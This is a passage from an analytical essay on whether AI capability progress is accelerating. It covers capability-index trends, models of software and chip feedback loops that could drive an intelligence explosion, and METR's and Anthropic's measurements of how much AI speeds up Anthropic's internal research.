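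Astra was also about three points above the line, well within its interval. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by 11.5 points, or about 27 points a year, nearly double the reasoning trend's 14 points a year. But that rate is based on only two models, and no model set a record in July or August, so someone measuring progress at the end of August would have found that it had stopped.

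Unreleased models may show more acceleration. The METR assessment that found a doubled pace at Anthropic used the company's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall estimate of the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule that out. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

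### Four explanations for a speed-up

Mythos appeared only two months after Claude Opus 4.6 but represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. The highest estimate took Opus 4.6 as the turning point, so it depended on only two months of progress. In spring 2026, after Mythos appeared, Todd considered four explanations, which lead to different expectations about later models.

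The simplest explanation is chance. One unusually good model hardly changes a long trend, and later models should fall back towards it. Anthropic had also been behind its competitors on the ECI and may have been catching up, which would speed up its own progress without any change at the frontier. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos close to the trend for the whole industry, though it was far ahead of Anthropic's own trend.

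Anthropic may also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Such an increase brings progress forward. Scores should then jump once and go back to rising at the old pace, because no company can repeat the increase every few months.

If Mythos instead learned general agent skills, as in the argument for super-exponential horizons, scores on long agent tasks should keep accelerating. They should also rise faster than scores on short questions, where planning and error correction matter less.

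The last possibility is that AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster, in which case progress should keep speeding up as the models improve. Todd doubted that the effect was large enough at the time and thought chance and extra compute were the most plausible explanations, but did not rule out the other two.

At first, the models that followed supported Todd's caution. GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June set new ECI records at about the pace of the previous year and a half. Astra and Fable 5.2 then moved above the trend. Catching up can't explain Fable 5.2's lead over every other company's models. Extra compute remains a possible explanation because Anthropic has not disclosed how much it used for training. Two or three more records would help show whether this was a one-off jump, with later scores rising parallel to the old trend line, or the start of a steeper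 line, which would be the second change in slope since 2024.

Even a second bend could have a temporary cause. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, but that share cannot keep rising, so progress may slow again unless developers find another method with as much room to grow.

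### Mathematics and programming

The three metrics that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Progress did not accelerate on every programming benchmark. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected.

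Models still do much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

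These results show that models' level of judgement is low, but not how fast it is improving. An ability that starts far behind others can improve just as quickly. METR found similar exponential trends across fields with very different time horizons. To find out whether progress in judgement has accelerated, researchers would need to give the same open-ended tasks to models from several years and have people grade the results.

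The ECI can't settle this either, because it reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If developers concentrate on the skills that most benchmarks test, an index built from those benchmarks can rise faster even while other abilities improve at their old pace.

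## Could AI research by AI keep growth accelerating?

A new training method can speed up progress once, but for progress to keep accelerating, some process has to be sped up by its own results. The main candidate is AI that does AI research, because better models would speed up the research that produces better models. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of this kind in 1965. A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, however. The loop in Kurzweil's model of computing produced, by itself, only ordinary exponential growth.

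### When a feedback loop accelerates

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out the condition for acceleration. Progress accelerates only if *r*, the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles, is greater than 1. Once cumulative input has doubled, growing it by another 1% takes twice as much new input, so output has to double to keep the growth rate steady.

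Suppose a system has 200 units of accumulated input, produces 20 units of output a month and adds a tenth of that output to its input. Its input then grows by 1% a month. The table shows the monthly output and the input's growth rate as the input doubles twice.

| Accumulated input | *r* = ½ | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 units, 1% | 20 units, 1% | 20 units, 1% |
| 400 | 28 units, 0.7% | 40 units, 1% | 80 units, 2% |
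| 800 | 40 units, 0.5% | 80 units, 1% | 320 units, 4% |
| Time for the two doublings | 83 and 117 months | 69 and 69 months | 50 and 25 months |

All three systems have feedback and keep growing, but only the last one has shrinking doubling times. If *r* stayed at 2, all its later doublings would happen within the next 25 months, which is another finite-time singularity.

In symbols, if *X* is the accumulated input and the system always reinvests the same share of its output, the growth rate of *X* is proportional to *X*^(*r* − 1). Differentiating gives

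*g*′ = (*r* − 1)*g*²

*g*″ = 2(*r* − 1)²*g*³

When *r* is above 1, *g*′ and *g*″ are both positive, so the growth rate rises by larger and larger amounts. This is lasting jerk on a logarithmic scale, the strongest meaning people give to the word. When *r* is below 1, *g*″ is still positive, but the growth rate falls.

Forethought's historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it. The acceleration ended when families chose to have fewer children, so a loop with high returns can still stop if people no longer feed its output back in. Physical limits can also stop such a loop, because *r* falls below 1 as a technology approaches them.

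### Three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways to use chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. The last column of the table gives the possible gain before each loop reaches physical limits. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough.

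| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate progress | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ |

Only the two chip loops increase compute. Chip technology makes each chip faster, and chip production makes more chips. The software loop gets more out of each FLOP, so it could make capabilities accelerate even if training compute stayed flat.

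Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip engineers often learn through apprenticeship, and many of their experiments need a laboratory. Automating factory construction requires robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

The software loop would start first, and its returns are the least certain. Epoch AI's estimates of *r* for software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. The most relevant estimate, for training image classifiers, is about 1.4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted such figures for limited compute and for gains in ability as well as efficiency, and estimated *r* at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

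For chip technology, Forethought starts from a historical *r* of about 5. It lowers this to 3 because researchers' thinking is only part of the input, doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow better models, and then lowers it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. Each adjustment is a judgement, but *r* could be much lower than 4 without falling below 1. For chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so *r* is at least 1 if raw materials don't run out, and any improvement in the robots raises it.

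Loops that run together add their returns. A software loop with an *r* of 0.7 would slow down on its own, and so would a chip loop with an *r* of 0.5, but together they have an *r* of 1.2 and would speed up. Forethought therefore gives a 75% chance of acceleration when AI automates both software and chip technology, and 90% when it automates all three. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and any decision to slow down.

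### How far could automation shorten building times?

A delay doesn't change *r*, but it limits how fast a loop can turn. If chip-making capacity multiplies by *m* during each building cycle of *L* years, it grows by a factor of

*m*^(1/*L*)

a year. With an eightfold expansion in each three-year cycle, capacity doubles every year. If automation halved the cycle to eighteen months without making each expansion smaller, capacity would quadruple every year. But that would be a single rise in the growth rate. To keep the rate rising, *L* would have to keep falling, or each expansion would have to be larger than the last.

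*L* can't fall to zero. A leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build today. If planning and design took up one of those years and AI reduced it to a day, three or four years would remain. Robots could build the shell faster, but the owner would still have to wait for lithography machines, so their makers would have to automate as well. xAI built Colossus quickly, which suggests that construction times can be shortened somewhat. But a chip factory is much more complicated, and nobody has yet shown how far robots could shorten its construction.

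Chip design could improve sooner. In interviews reported in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), chip experts expected an AI designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people to raise performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year. That would make hardware progress two to four times as fast. They thought a perfect GPU design might bring a gain of 10 to 100 times or more, though such a gain can happen only once.

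Forethought expects the chip production loop to start with the smallest speed-up. By then, the number of chips used for AI training may already be growing very fast, because developers have been devoting a larger share of existing chips to training. That source of growth would run out as the share neared 100%, and the loop would have to replace it before it could make growth accelerate.

### How fast could the software loop run?

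Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant and assume that no one pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much it gets out of a given amount of compute, *L* the research labour and *C* the compute for experiments. In their model

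d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

where research input *R* is proportional to *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α), and AI labour *L* is proportional to *S*. Here *a* is a constant, and α is the weight of labour relative to compute. λ allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, and β for ideas that get harder to find. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before, with *p* = λα and *r* = λα/β.

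If *p* is 0.3, for example, replacing each researcher with 30 × 30, or 900, researcher-equivalents would make software progress 900^0.3, or about 7.7, times as fast at first. That is close to Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 8 for the initial speed-up. They also assume that total AI progress has been equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 each year, with half of that (on a logarithmic scale) coming from software. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling of software would take about four weeks. The table shows how long software alone would then take to match several years of recent progress, ignoring any limit on how good software can get.

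| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Three years of progress | Ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 14 months | 15 years |
| 1 | the same | 9 months | 2½ years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 10% shorter | 6 months | 9 months |

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain parameters. They concluded that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They put the chances of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months at about 40% and 10%.

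Judging by the table, the 60% estimate is weak evidence about jerk. At the median initial speed-up, three years of progress fit into nine months even if progress never accelerates further. Fitting ten years into one requires either a much larger initial speed-up or high returns that last through ten orders of magnitude of improvement, and Davidson and Houlden think software may reach its limits after anywhere from 6 to 16. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and all its odds are conditional on fully automated researchers already existing.

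### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests need compute. The equation above assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce compute to some extent. If α is ½ and no work is duplicated, 100 times as much labour makes research 10 times as fast on the same chips. But if every useful idea needs a test of a fixed size, extra AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for chips. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the equation's assumption is important. They cite sceptics including Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

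The model can also show what happens if compute for experiments keeps growing while *r* is below 1. The growth rate of software then settles at

*g*_software = ((1 − α) / α) × (*r* / (1 − *r*)) × *g*_compute

With α at ½ and *r* at 0.5, software improves at the same rate as compute grows. With *r* at 0.8, software improves at four times that rate, so if experiment compute grew 1.5-fold a year, software would improve about fivefold a year. Extra chips for running the AI researchers would raise the multiple further. Automated research could greatly amplify the effect of compute growth, but if compute growth slowed, software progress would eventually slow in the same proportion. Progress could keep accelerating after the supply of chips levelled off only if *r* were above 1.

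### Algorithms that need scale

Some improvements help only in large training runs, which casts doubt on the estimates of *r* themselves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example. A mixture of experts might use compute 1.1 times as efficiently as a dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficiently at 10²⁵ FLOP. A common way to estimate *r* is

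*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If developers invent a method and then train much larger models with it, the larger models make the method look better, which raises the numerator and therefore *r*. During a software explosion, compute would hardly grow, so new methods wouldn't get this boost.

Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. In another invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new ones look about 3.3 times as efficient. A fairer test would use the new algorithms to train a model with the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the new ones are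 only 2.5 times as efficient.

On a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is about three-quarters of 3.3. The same correction would lower an *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9, implying slowdown instead of acceleration. More frequent comparisons reduce the bias. Over three months, a company finds about a quarter of the year's new methods, and they benefit from only a quarter of the year's growth in compute. The bias in each quarterly comparison is therefore about a sixteenth of the yearly bias, and the four comparisons together have about a quarter of it. Correcting an *r* of 1.2 estimated from quarterly comparisons would lower it only to about 1.1.

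So Davidson's reply depends on how companies measure their progress, which outsiders don't know. Davidson asks the companies to publish the data. Even a small bias matters, because the central estimate of *r* is close to 1.

### What Anthropic measured

No company has fully automated its research, but Anthropic has tried to measure its own progress towards doing so. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

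*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

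The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done or whether Claude led the parts that matter most for the next model. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude reduced that time to zero while the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together. Claude models also produce the ratings, and their errors could all be in the same direction.

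Code output has risen much more, but it is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a survey with a small sample and questionable framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

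### What METR could and could not see

METR's November 2026 assessment looked at results rather than who did the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

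METR found that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the estimated increase was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

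Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. Both would help to estimate *r*. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

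The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on the cause of the acceleration, and there are some reasons to do so. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Anthropic's own figures were also close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in its private report and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

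METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told the team that they saw "signs of life".

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows at its old pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms require both labour and experiment compute. If these matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

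A tenfold speed-up would be a remarkable change. After Claude Mythos appeared in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up of everything employees do very unlikely. Anthropic's automation index is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. If 10% of research time got no help from AI, researchers could be ten times as fast only if everything else took no time. But the true unassisted share may be smaller, and researchers can switch to the work that AI speeds up most.

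Experiment compute may explain part of the gap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly test ideas faster has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labour then makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. If researchers also have twice the compute they would otherwise have had, they need less than six times the labour for the same speedup. After allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%.

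The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, while Tadepalli is talking about the chips that run experiments. Arguably, AI also caused the extra spending on experiments by making them more worthwhile. Even so, an acceleration that depends on ever more chips for experiments will fade when the supply of chips stops keeping up.

### A transition or a lasting acceleration?

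Progress can speed up during the switch from human to AI researchers whatever the value of *r*. Each newly automated task adds AI labour to the research, so the growth rate rises. This source of acceleration is bounded, like a chip's utilisation, because the share of work that AI leads can't exceed 100%. Claude leads 26%, so its share can't quadruple. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. After that, progress would accelerate only if the returns were high enough.

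One would therefore expect a doubled pace in 2026 at the start of either an intelligence explosion or a one-off speed-up that later fades. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that an explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. The two cases would start to differ only as automation neared completion. Each further doubling of software would then start to take longer if *r* were below 1, unless compute grew faster, while the doublings would keep getting shorter if *r* were above 1, even on a fixed stock of chips.
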